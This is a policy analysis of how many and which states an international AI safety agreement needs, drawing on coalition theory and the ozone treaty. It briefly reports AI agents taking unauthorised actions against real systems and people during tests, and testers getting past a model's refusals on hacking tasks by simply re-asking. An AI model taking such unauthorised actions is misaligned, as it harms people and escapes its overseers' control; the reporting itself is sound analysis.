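The rule is an approximation, because the careful developers still carry some risk. Suppose three developers have annual chances of a catastrophic accident of 1, 1 and 10 per cent, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then:

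1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) = 11.8 per cent

The total falls only to 10.9 per cent if the two careful developers halve their risk, but to 6.9 per cent if the careless one halves its own. An agreement that leaves out the careless developer's home state misses most of the available benefit, even if it has 190 other members.

The relevant states include a few that do not build frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues describe accounts, published in July 2026 by the UK's AISI and two frontier developers, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. AISI recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Schwab and colleagues classify the United Kingdom as a state without a frontier developer, so a rule about safe testing has to cover some states that a rule about training need not.

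A single outsider can defeat an agreement that aims to stop anyone from building a certain kind of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting development towards AI that far exceeds human ability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, though measurements from 2026 mostly suggest a shorter gap. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold until the next developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years".

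On those figures, China's membership adds roughly 18 months. The value of a third or fourth member depends on how far behind the next builder is, so a state that would need 20 years to catch up adds almost nothing for now. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt must eventually extend to all countries, since their aim could take decades to achieve. An agreement that only requires safety tests over the next two years could work with far fewer members.

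### Misuse of downloadable models

Open-weight models have to be considered both before and after release. Before release, the states that matter are those whose developers publish the strongest models, including the United States and China. One release is enough to make a capability available everywhere, so the least cautious publisher determines whether it spreads. France and Canada may also belong in this group, since Schwab and colleagues note that Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models, though below the frontier.

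After release, the list includes almost every state. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on unmonitored private systems. The developer can't recall the model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

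Running capable models is also cheap. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer. According to Epoch AI, the Firefox attacks that GLM 5.3 wrote cost about $1,000 each. Even the strict data-centre rule proposed by Scher and colleagues would miss some of this use, because it would require monitoring only for groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and one gaming card is far below that limit.

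How much each additional state helps at this stage depends on the harm. For ordinary fraud or hacking, the efforts of different states roughly add up. If ten more governments prosecute offenders, there will probably be fewer attacks, even though criminals elsewhere continue. Preventing the use of a weapon that could cause a pandemic is a weakest-link problem, because a failure in any one of about 193 states may be enough to cause the harm.

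No agreement is likely to make every government equally vigilant. For the most dangerous capabilities, it is therefore much more practical to act before release, when few states are involved, and to use the months before open models catch up to strengthen defences. Wide membership still helps with policing, but it can't make up for the absence of a state whose companies release the models.

### Data centres that move abroad

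Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity from member states to states outside the agreement. Barrett describes the same problem in pollution control. When one group of countries cuts emissions, its industries' costs rise, and production shifts to countries that have made no cuts.

AI developers have already shown that they can move training abroad. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres to get round American restrictions. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes another case, in which Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there.

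These cases show that training can move across borders, sometimes quickly. They are weaker evidence that safety rules would drive training abroad, because the companies moved to get better chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the industry's broader warnings about rules, including OpenAI's claim that "regulatory arbitrage" would push development towards places with little oversight. It describes the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI as largely a myth. Companies gain less by leaving if the likely destinations have rules of their own.

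Governments could still underestimate the number of possible hosts. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models the effects of moving data centres from places where energy is scarce to places where it is plentiful. Much of the relocated capacity leaves the United States and Europe, and most of it goes to Canada, the Nordic countries, the Arabian Peninsula and Latin America. The model is about energy and land, so it doesn't predict how companies would respond to a safety treaty, but it shows which states could have room for their data centres.

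Recruiting a state that hosts displaced training may only move the training to another state. Suppose a rule stops 100 units of training in member states and 40 of them reappear in state H, so leakage is 40 per cent. If H joins and 35 of those units move to state J, leakage falls only to 35 per cent. If no other state has suitable chips and power, it falls to zero. A host's membership therefore reduces leakage most when few other states could host the training.

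Members can also reduce leakage without recruiting every host state. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends coordinating data-centre taxes across jurisdictions, but also considers taxing consumption, because companies can move computers more easily than customers. A safety rule could similarly apply to any model sold in member states, wherever its developer trained it.

A state can also apply rules to its companies' operations abroad. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite a finding that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. If both governments did this, their rules could cover much of the capacity in countries that had not signed the agreement. The host country's help would still matter for inspections and for any data centre owned by a local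 company.

### Military use

A builder can refuse to sell a military system or attach conditions to the sale, but the buyer decides how its forces use the system. Open-weight models also weaken the builder's control over supply, because armed forces can adapt a model without asking the developer. A rule on military use therefore needs buyers as well as builders to take part.

Kerry and colleagues hold that the United States and China must agree first. This is plausible for the most advanced systems, since neither government is likely to give up an advantage that the other keeps. It is less convincing as a claim about every regional conflict. Two neighbours could agree that a person must approve each strike, and this would reduce the danger between them even if Washington and Beijing had not agreed on anything.

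For rules of this kind, whether rivals join together matters more than how many states join. Suppose four states form two pairs of rivals. If one state from each pair signs, half the states are members, but each signatory has a strong reason to leave because its rival is free to ignore the rule. If both states in one pair signed instead, half would still be members, but one of the two rivalries would be safer. An assessment of the 2026 REAIM text should therefore check which of the 35 governments that endorsed it have a rival that also did.

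### Reporting and responding to incidents

Wide membership helps most clearly with incident reporting. The same model may be used in 100 countries, and a failure may first appear in any of them. Suppose each member state has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a particular fault. The chance that at least one reports it is 67 per cent with five members, 89 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 20. Each new member helps, but less than the one before. A state adds more if it uses the model in different languages or applications, because it is likely to find faults that others miss.

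Membership is of little use, however, if the duty to report is too narrow. Barrett gives the example of SARS, a respiratory disease that spread around the world within weeks after China kept its outbreak secret. China was bound by the International Health Regulations, but at the time these required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS. Governments have since revised the regulations.

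AI reporting rules have similar gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's frontier AI law with the European Union's AI Act, which found that neither law required reports of near misses or provided a way to combine related incidents too small to report individually. They found the same gaps in the states they studied. A hundred new members with these rules would still miss many early warnings.

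Public databases partly fill the gap, but their totals can mislead. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though some of the rise may reflect closer attention. The OECD's monitor classes the Malaysian hard-drive case as an incident or hazard, although it involved getting around export controls rather than a malfunction. States need common definitions before they can usefully pool their reports, and Chatham House thinks they can agree on these even when political tensions are high.

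### What wide membership can add

Capability spreads, so a state with no frontier developer today may have one later. Kerry and colleagues give the example of China, which built successfully on open models with DeepSeek's R1. States are also easier to recruit before they have an industry to protect. In the ten-state world, for example, states C to J gave up almost nothing by joining.

The weakness of this argument is that a government may not keep a promise that requires nothing of it today once keeping it becomes difficult. A party can leave the Council of Europe's convention on about three months' notice. Early membership still has some value, because a government that wants to leave has to do so openly, and its officials will already have experience with the rules. This is a good reason to recruit the likely next builders early, but not to delay an agreement until everyone has signed,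 since more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, according to the figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite.

States without frontier developers may also control something that developers need. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), attributes China's shortage of computing power to the United States, Japan and the Netherlands tightening export rules on chip-making technology. The Dutch company ASML restricts sales of its advanced chip-printing machines to China. Japan and the Netherlands, which have no frontier developers, thus have more influence over what Chinese companies can build than most signatories of any AI declaration.

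But this is a reason to recruit particular states rather than more states. A country that supplies minerals or energy has similar influence only if buyers can't easily switch suppliers. States can also use such influence without an AI agreement, as the Netherlands and Japan have done with their export rules.

Large markets are a more disputed source of influence. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of whether the European Union's rules will change AI models worldwide. One view is that they won't, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and provide the extra paperwork only in Europe. The other is that they will, because the safety measures in the Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market is expensive. The second argument is stronger for rules that change how a company trains a model, while the first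 is stronger for rules that require documentation or disclosure. A large market should therefore use its influence on training and safeguards, where companies can't comply through paperwork alone.

People affected by AI also have a claim to a voice, and this argument doesn't depend on risk. Camelli and de Mooij argue that AI concentrates capability in a few states and companies while its consequences cross borders, and that rules made by small groups of states would reflect the power of those few. For example, Schwab and colleagues report that eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention. Five were Latin American and the others were rich OECD members, so no African state took part in the negotiations. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

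Adding signatures at the end would not have fixed this, and a government that can't send experts may have little influence even during the drafting. The claim also doesn't require every state to have a veto over technical decisions. The members of a small agreement could publish drafts, pay for delegations from poorer states and answer their objections, which would give those states more influence than being listed as endorsers.

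States that never sign an agreement may still follow its norms if these are widely shared, whether to protect their reputations or to satisfy customers and allies. Campaigners for the landmine and nuclear ban treaties have relied on such effects. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, argue that regional bodies can get similar results from different rules. They analysed 327 official documents from the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20, and found the same ten priorities in all four.

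This is evidence of common interests, but not much evidence about frontier risk. The ten priorities include the digital economy, gender equality, education, work and climate policy, and none is specifically about testing or limiting the most capable models. Agreement on a topic also doesn't show that any government changed its behaviour. Norms against particular uses, such as making sexual images of children, are more likely to work, because most governments already oppose those uses and can recognise a violation.

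### What wide membership can cost

Adding negotiators usually slows bargaining. Even Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, accept that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards. When AI capabilities change within months, a rule that takes five years to negotiate may be obsolete by the time it is adopted.

Negotiators can reduce the delay by separating membership from decision-making. Scher and colleagues would let as many countries as possible join, but would start with a governing council of only the United States and China and limit the number of parties needed to change the rules. Decisions would be faster, but smaller states would have less of the say they are asking for. The World Health Organization uses a milder method. When its assembly adopts regulations, they bind every member except those that explicitly reject them, so the organisation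 doesn't have to wait for each state to ratify.

Wide agreements may have weaker texts, because negotiators remove whatever a reluctant state won't accept. Barrett argues that governments had to dilute the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to get countries to take part. Kyoto is a poor example of how adding members weakens a treaty, though, because the concessions went to states whose participation mattered. Anomaly points out that its emission limits were meant to apply to only 38 wealthy countries, and the United States still stayed out. An AI agreement with only two members could be just as weak if one of them refused anything stronger.

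Group size matters more when every member must accept the same duties. One remedy is a broad agreement with stricter annexes for the states that have developers, chips or data centres. Chatham House also favours letting smaller coalitions move ahead within the UN process, to prevent gridlock. But governments may sign the broad agreement, claim success and never negotiate the annexes.

Finally, a campaign for more members can draw attention away from the states that matter. Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that attempts by states without frontier developers to constrain frontier development are marginal and now counterproductive, and that these states should concentrate on how people and companies use AI. His argument is persuasive for duties that only a developer's home state can enforce, but less so for chip equipment, model testing and incident reports, where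 some states without frontier developers have real influence.

Whether the effort is a distraction depends on whose time it takes. A small state's diplomat who spends two days at a UN meeting could not have used that time to get Washington and Beijing to agree. Much more is lost if American and Chinese negotiators spend a year on a declaration that imposes no duties. Before recruiting members, organisers can apply a sensible test from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is whether cooperation covers "the actors and activities relevant to the hazard".

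### Which states each risk requires

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above. It assumes that developers continue to release open-weight models.

| Risk | How efforts combine | States that must be in | How soon the list is likely to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or loss of control in frontier development | Mostly weakest link, among builders and testers | United States and China; for testing rules, also states such as the United Kingdom | Perhaps two years until the next builder; sooner for testers |
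| Misuse of open-weight models, before release | Weakest link, among publishers | States whose developers release the strongest models, now mainly China and the United States | Within a year or two, if French, Canadian or other developers catch up |
| Misuse of open-weight models, after release | Sum for common crimes; weakest link for catastrophic ones | Almost all | Already almost universal; each new capability spreads within months |
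| Data centres moving abroad | Depends on how many other hosts remain | Home states of the companies, states that control chips, and hosts such as Malaysia | At once where servers are for rent; several years where companies must build |
| Military use | By pairs or groups of rivals | United States and China for the most advanced systems; both sides of each regional rivalry | Already growing, as more armed forces buy or adapt AI |
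| Undetected or unreported incidents | Every reporter helps, with diminishing returns | Developers' home states first, then as many users as possible | Already wide; grows as use spreads |
| Lack of safety methods | Best shot | One capable state, or enough states to share the cost | No need to grow |

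## How coalition theory finds the smallest group that works

Controlling a risk may require an agreement that includes particular states, but those states may have no reason to join or stay. Economists use coalition theory, a branch of game theory, to work out which groups would gain by cooperating and which would stay together without an outside authority to enforce the agreement. Most of this work is about pollution treaties, where each state would prefer that the others cut pollution.

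### Schelling's smallest worthwhile group

Much of the theory starts from a number that Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, called k. He studied yes-or-no choices in which each person does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The number k is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating together, even if everybody else refuses. Those who refuse gain more, because they get the benefit without contributing.

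How k changes with the total number of people, n, depends on the problem. If shipowners want a lighthouse, k of them can break even by sharing the cost, no matter how many others use the light for free. Cooperation is much harder in whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, the rest won't gain by holding back, however many they are, so the number of ships outside the agreement matters more than the number inside it.

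Schelling also gives the example of a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. Owners who join a scheme sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 have to join, which leaves 30 of their vessels and 10 outsiders on the water at any one time. With 120 owners, all of them have to join.

A few states can pay for AI safety research and still come out ahead, as with the lighthouse. An agreement to stop building a dangerous kind of system is more like the whaling scheme, because its value depends on who is still building.

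Schelling's k shows whether the cooperators are better off than they would have been without cooperation. They can be better off and still fall well short of the agreement's aim, so k is not the same as the minimum effective coalition.

### A treaty that enforces itself

A group that gains by cooperating may still break up if each member would gain more by leaving. Barrett therefore looked for treaties that are self-enforcing in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists first used this test to study cartels.

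The simplest version of the model is close to one in Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. There are N identical states, and each decides whether to restrain itself, for example by not training untested systems. Restraint costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. If z states restrain themselves, the payoffs are:

state that restrains itself = bz − c

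state that does not = bz

The model assumes that b < c < Nb. A state that acts alone therefore loses, but all states gain if all of them act. The members of a treaty choose together, so a treaty with s members is worth carrying out only if bs is at least c. The stable size is the smallest that passes this test:

stable number of members = c ÷ b, rounded up to a whole number

(If c ÷ b is already a whole number, the members only break even, and Barrett's version then needs one more member.)

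Suppose there are ten states, with c = 10 and b = 4. Then c ÷ b is 2.5, and the stable treaty has three members.

| Members restraining themselves | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | No outsiders |

If one of the three members leaves, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they stop as well. The state that left then gets zero instead of the 2 it would get by staying. A fourth state does better by staying out. The three will carry on without it, so it gets 12 as an outsider and would get only 6 as a member.

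The seven outsiders do well under this treaty, receiving 12 each, while the three members receive 2 each. The total payoff is 90, compared with 300 if all ten states restrained themselves. If the agreement's aim required restraint by at least seven states, the stable treaty would fail to achieve it.

Because states deal with each other for decades, they could in principle keep any number of members in an agreement by threatening to end all cooperation if anyone left. Barrett objects that this threat is not credible in a large group, because the states that carried it out would hurt themselves and would soon agree to start cooperating again. He considers a milder punishment, in which the others stop restraining themselves for a while and the offender makes amends by restraining itself alone.

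With c = 10 and b = 4, each punisher gets 4 during the punishment. In a treaty of three states, they would get only 2 by forgiving the offender at once, so they are willing to punish. In a treaty of four, forgiving would get them 6, so they would rather forgive. A state considering cheating knows this, so the largest treaty that can hold is again three states.

The next table shows which treaties can be large, which is the model's most uncomfortable result. It varies only the benefit, keeping ten states and a cost of 10.

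| Benefit b | Stable members | Total gain if all ten cooperate | Total gain from the stable treaty | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

When restraint is very valuable, two states will restrain themselves even if the other eight don't. When it is barely worth its cost, the treaty needs every state and collapses if any of them leaves. In one of Barrett's examples, a treaty can sustain full cooperation among 150 states, but restraint costs each state 149 and gives every state a benefit of 1, so each gains only 1 when all 150 cooperate. Having many members is therefore no evidence that a treaty achieves much, even if they all comply.

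### Unequal states and side payments

The assumption that all states are identical is wrong for frontier AI. In the ten-state world, only A and B build frontier systems. Suppose that when A restrains itself, every state gains 6 and A gives up 9, and that when B does so, every state gains 4 and B gives up 7. Either would have a net loss of 3 by acting alone. If both act, every state gains 10, so A comes out ahead by 1 and B by 3. The pair is stable because if one leaves, the other stops, and both lose these net gains. The other eight states have no frontier development to restrain.

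When states are unequal, the smallest group that works has to be defined by naming its members, because a rule that asks for "any two states" could be met by two states that are not enough. This applies almost completely to AI.

Inequality also means a treaty can be worthwhile overall but not for every state it needs. If A's cost rises to 11, A loses 1 from the treaty while B still gains 3. B can pay A 2, which leaves each with a gain of 1. B has no reason to stop paying, because the treaty would collapse without either state.

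Payments help much less when no single payer is essential. In the treaty of three identical states, each member would gain 4 if a fourth joined, and the fourth would lose 6. The members could each pay 2 to cover that loss and still be better off. But then any of them could leave, the remaining three states would keep the treaty going, and the leaver would get 12 instead of 4. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) concludes that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing agreement can sustain.

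The result changes if the payers can commit to paying. Li, Fujita and Zhang (2024), in *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule*, model a group of "supporters", richer states that stay outside a pollution treaty and pay all the others to join. The scheme starts only if enough supporters take part, which stops each rich state from leaving the others to pay. In their simulations, when rich states value clean air much more than poor ones do, the scheme needs fewer supporters and the treaty is larger. Differences in the cost of cutting pollution have little effect on the treaty's size.

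The model assumes that supporters will keep paying, because rich states care about their reputations. That is a strong assumption for AI, since the payments might have to continue for many years. The states without developers could in theory pay the builders to be careful, since they get the benefit of 10 for nothing. But a government that expects AI to decide its military position is unlikely to accept money for slowing down. Chips, electricity or access to markets might be more persuasive to a smaller builder that lacks them.

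### Penalties on states that stay out

Members can also penalize states that stay outside. With c = 10 and b = 4, a state that joins an established treaty loses 10 and gains 4 from its own restraint, a net loss of 6. Any penalty above 6 makes joining the better choice, and all ten states join.

A penalty that grows with the membership is more realistic, because ten countries closing their markets do more damage than three. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 1 on every outsider, at no cost to itself.

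| Existing members | Next state's payoff if it stays out | Next state's payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 9 | 27 | 30 |

With three members, the penalty is too weak to attract a fourth. Once there are seven, every other state wants to join. The treaty can therefore settle at three members or at ten, depending on whether it passes the tipping point. Barrett describes this as turning participation into a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most of the others are doing.

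In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) call the smallest group that can tip everyone else in this way a "minimum critical coalition". An organiser who can find seven states willing to start together does not have to persuade the remaining three.

The weak point is the assumption that penalties do no harm to the members that impose them. Trade restrictions hurt both sides, so outsiders may doubt that members will impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

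In AI, the obvious penalty is to withhold advanced chips, which, unlike a tariff, also slows the outsider's development. The threat is believable because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict exports to China. However, it works only on states that depend on imports, and it weakens as they learn to make their own chips. No group of states could easily use it against the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and controls many of the exports itself.

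### When one state keeps building

The pollution model leaves out rivalry. A state that cuts its emissions doesn't usually fear that a neighbour's power stations will give that neighbour control over it. In an AI race, a state that holds back may lose something for every builder that does not. If that loss is r per unrestrained builder, and there are N builders in all, the payoff to a restrained builder becomes:

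bz − c − r(N − z)

The smallest group that gains by restraining itself is then:

k = (c + rN) ÷ (b + r), rounded up

With five builders, and c = 10 and b = 4 as before, k is 3 without rivalry. It rises to 4 if r is 3 and to 5 if r is 12. At r = 12, restraint makes sense only if every builder takes part, and a sixth builder would raise k to 6. AI restraint is like Schelling's lighthouse when there is no rivalry and like his whaling scheme when rivalry is strong.

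Rivalry makes an agreement harder to start, but it can make the agreement easier to sustain. When all five builders are needed, none can openly leave and still benefit from the others' restraint, because the others will end their restraint too. Each builder gets 10 inside the agreement and nothing if it collapses. The free riding that limits pollution treaties therefore disappears among the builders, as long as everyone can see who has left.

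Secret cheating is another matter. Suppose a builder that cheats undetected also wins a prize, V, for being the only one that has not restrained itself. If the others catch it in time, the agreement collapses and it gets nothing. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − q)(16 + V), where q is the chance of being caught in time and 16 is the benefit from the other four builders' restraint. Honest membership is worth 10. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is:

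q = 1 − 10 ÷ (16 + V)

With no prize, a chance of detection of about 38 per cent is enough. The chance has to be 90 per cent if the prize is 84, and 99 per cent if the prize is 984. For a government that believes the first state to build a certain system will dominate the rest for good, the prize V is very large, and inspectors might never be reliable enough to satisfy its rivals.

Barrett finds that a treaty that can deter states from leaving can also deter them from breaking its rules, without any further penalty. The worst the other members can do to a state that cheats is stop cooperating, which they would also do if it left. This result may not hold in an AI race, because the punishment may come too late to matter. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by only a few months, so members would have to discover a secret training run within weeks.

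Nobody has measured b, c, r or V for frontier AI, so we can't use these formulas to calculate how many states a real agreement needs. They do show what governments would have to agree on. An official who dismisses catastrophic risk, as Kratsios did at the Security Council, is in effect saying that b is small, and one who sees AI as a contest for world power is in effect saying that V is large. Further negotiation over wording would not settle either disagreement.

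### What a minimum participation clause does to incentives

In the ten-state example with c = 10 and b = 4, if an entry-into-force clause requires all ten states to ratify, each state gets 30 if it ratifies with the others and zero if it stays out, so each has good reason to ratify. If the clause requires seven, the stable result is seven members with 18 each and three outsiders with 28 each. Without a clause, the treaty would have three members.

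*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models the choice of a minimum participation clause as a three-stage game. States first choose the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then how much to do. A state that expects to stay outside can still support a high minimum, because the clause makes other states cooperate and it will share the benefit.

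McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, derive how identical states would vote if none of them knew who would end up inside. In the example, a state has an s in ten chance of being one of s members, so its expected payoff is:

(s ÷ 10)(4s − 10) + (1 − s ÷ 10)(4s) = 3s

The expected payoff is 9 with a minimum of three, 21 with seven and 30 with ten, so everyone votes for ten.

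Real governments usually have a fair idea of whether they will end up inside or outside a treaty. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find that requiring every state to join before the treaty takes effect would be efficient, but that a state with enough bargaining power can get a weaker rule that leaves it free to stay out. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed climate negotiators and similarly found that delegates from small countries favoured a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries preferred a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted a low emissions threshold, which would let the treaty start without them.

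Laboratory experiments give some support to strict participation rules. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, put people in groups of four and let them form an institution that made its members contribute everything they had to a common fund. Some groups needed all four people to join, and others needed only three. A third set first tried for four and could try again with three if that failed. If all four joined, each ended up with 1.6 times the starting amount. If three joined, each of them ended up with 1.2 times the starting amount, and the free rider ended up with 2.2 times. Lowering the requirement did not make groups form the institution more often, and the groups that required or first tried for all four did best overall.

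The voting experiment by McEvoy and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the best result required everyone to join, most groups formed a coalition, and most of those coalitions were the right size. When it required only half the group, the efficient coalition formed in 23 per cent of trials. Even in groups that had voted for the efficient size, it formed only about half the time. The researchers attribute this to some people disliking unequal results enough to give up money to prevent free riding.

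These were small groups of equals with perfect enforcement, so they are weak evidence about 193 unequal states. The dislike of free riders could still matter for AI agreements. A legislature might refuse to ratify a treaty that would clearly benefit its country, because a rival would get the same benefit without taking on any duties.

A minimum participation clause often does less than its wording suggests. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum. In those cases, the clause probably helps states act together but does little to stop free riding.

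Its effect on incentives may also end on the day the treaty starts. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership later falls below the number it needed to take effect. In the example with a minimum of seven, a member that leaves afterwards gets 24 instead of 18, because the other six still gain by carrying on. The next member has the same reason to leave, and the treaty could shrink back to three. The models avoid this problem because the states in them decide only once. A real AI treaty would need a rule that suspends everyone's duties if an essential member leaves.

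### Whether wide membership makes a treaty shallow

The models take members' obligations as fixed and calculate how many states will join. Negotiators choose the obligations and the number of members together, and researchers have argued for decades about whether getting more members requires weaker obligations.

The dispute began when the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaty promises without sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996, in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, that states comply because their treaties require so little. In a passage Barrett quotes, they write that "states are avoiding deep cooperation" because they are unwilling or unable to take on the burden of enforcement.

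Barrett tested both views by assuming that every state always keeps its promises. Deep cooperation could still fail, because international law does not oblige states to make promises. On this account, the Chayeses may be right about compliance, and Downs and his co-authors may be right that most treaties are shallow, though for a different reason than they gave.

In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a treaty gets deeper results if it starts with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others later. Starting with everyone lets the most reluctant governments weaken the terms.

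Gilligan replied in 2004 that this conflict between breadth and depth comes from assuming that all members must accept the same duty. Suppose three states are willing to accept duties of 10, 6 and 2.

| Treaty | Members | Total of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Same duty for all three | 3 | 6 |
| Same duty, without the most reluctant state | 2 | 12 |
| Same duty, only the keenest state | 1 | 10 |
| A different duty for each state | 3 | 18 |

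Admitting the third state cuts the total in half if all states have a common duty, but adds 2 to the total if each state can have its own.

Gilligan's argument fits AI well for states without developers, which can accept duties on incident reports or chip exports without weakening the rules for builders. It helps much less when the reluctant state is a builder. A special duty of 2 for the United States or China would leave most of the danger in place, and under strong rivalry the other builders would probably refuse a duty of 10.

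Bernauer and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off between depth and participation in 2013, using data on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They examined how separate features of depth were related to the number of states that joined. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer members. Monitoring and enforcement provisions were not linked to lower membership, and treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes had more members. They concluded that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more states.

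This is the best evidence of the three, because the other two arguments are mainly theoretical, but it has limits. Negotiators may include strong monitoring only when they know states will accept it, which would make monitoring look harmless in the data. The count also gives each state the same weight, so losing the United States would barely change it. And inspecting a data centre that a government considers vital to its security is far more intrusive than most environmental monitoring. The result is a good reason to include help and a way to settle disputes in an AI agreement, but only a weak reason to expect builders to accept inspectors.

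### Small groups and clubs

Some writers respond to these difficulties by proposing a small group. In his 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, the journalist Moisés Naím argued that global negotiations keep failing because they include too many countries, and that organisers should instead invite the smallest number that can have the largest effect on the problem. For climate change he put this number at about 20 countries, which produced roughly three-quarters of the world's greenhouse gases.

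Critics usually object that such groups set rules for people who had no part in making them. Naím accepted that the approach would look undemocratic, but thought the excluded countries would lose more from continued deadlock. They could also join later.

Coalition theory also suggests that a group can contain all the important states and still fall apart, because states in a small group are still tempted to let others do the work. Barrett gives an example with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, in which even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation. Naím's method is a good way to decide whom to invite, but it doesn't give the members a reason to stay.

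The economist William Nordhaus tried to supply one in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his proposed club would keep the price of carbon emissions above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions and found that no lasting club formed without tariffs. With a minimum price of $25 a ton, tariffs of a few per cent brought in most or all of the regions, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff attracted few.

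The results fit the simpler model of penalties, in which a state joins once staying out would be worse for it than accepting the duty. They also show that a modest penalty can be enough to get states to accept a modest duty, but not a very burdensome one.

Critics of the proposal object mainly to its tariffs. These would conflict with existing trade law, which Nordhaus wanted governments to amend, and the simulations assume that the targeted countries do not retaliate. If those countries retaliate, club members also lose economically, and some may prefer to leave.

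Retaliation would be a serious problem for a similar club in AI. If the United States stayed out, members would be penalising the country that supplies many of their most capable models and much of the computing power they rent. A tariff of a few per cent would also cost a leading builder little compared with what it might expect to gain by continuing alone. A club that included both the United States and China could put real pressure on a third builder, but penalties from smaller states are unlikely to persuade the United States and China to join.

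## What the ozone treaty shows about thresholds, trade limits and payments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a minimum participation clause with penalties for outsiders and payments to reluctant states, and every UN member has since joined it. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The most important are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and halons, once used in fire extinguishers. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that global emissions of these chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent by the mid-2000s.

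### From 29 states to all of them

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the treaty's secretariat and has counted its members from the start. According to the *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989), 24 states and the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, initially signed the treaty. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the EEC had ratified it or joined in an equivalent way.

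The next three rows of the table come from UNEP's data reports: *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption* (1990), *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) and *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992). The last two rows come from UNEP's press release *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014) and its page *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

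| Date | Members, not counting the EEC or EU | Their share of 1986 world consumption |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1988 | 29 | 83% |
| May 1990 | 56 | 90% |
| May 1991 | 70 | 93% |
| August 1992 | 82 | No figure given |
| December 2014 | 196 | Practically all |
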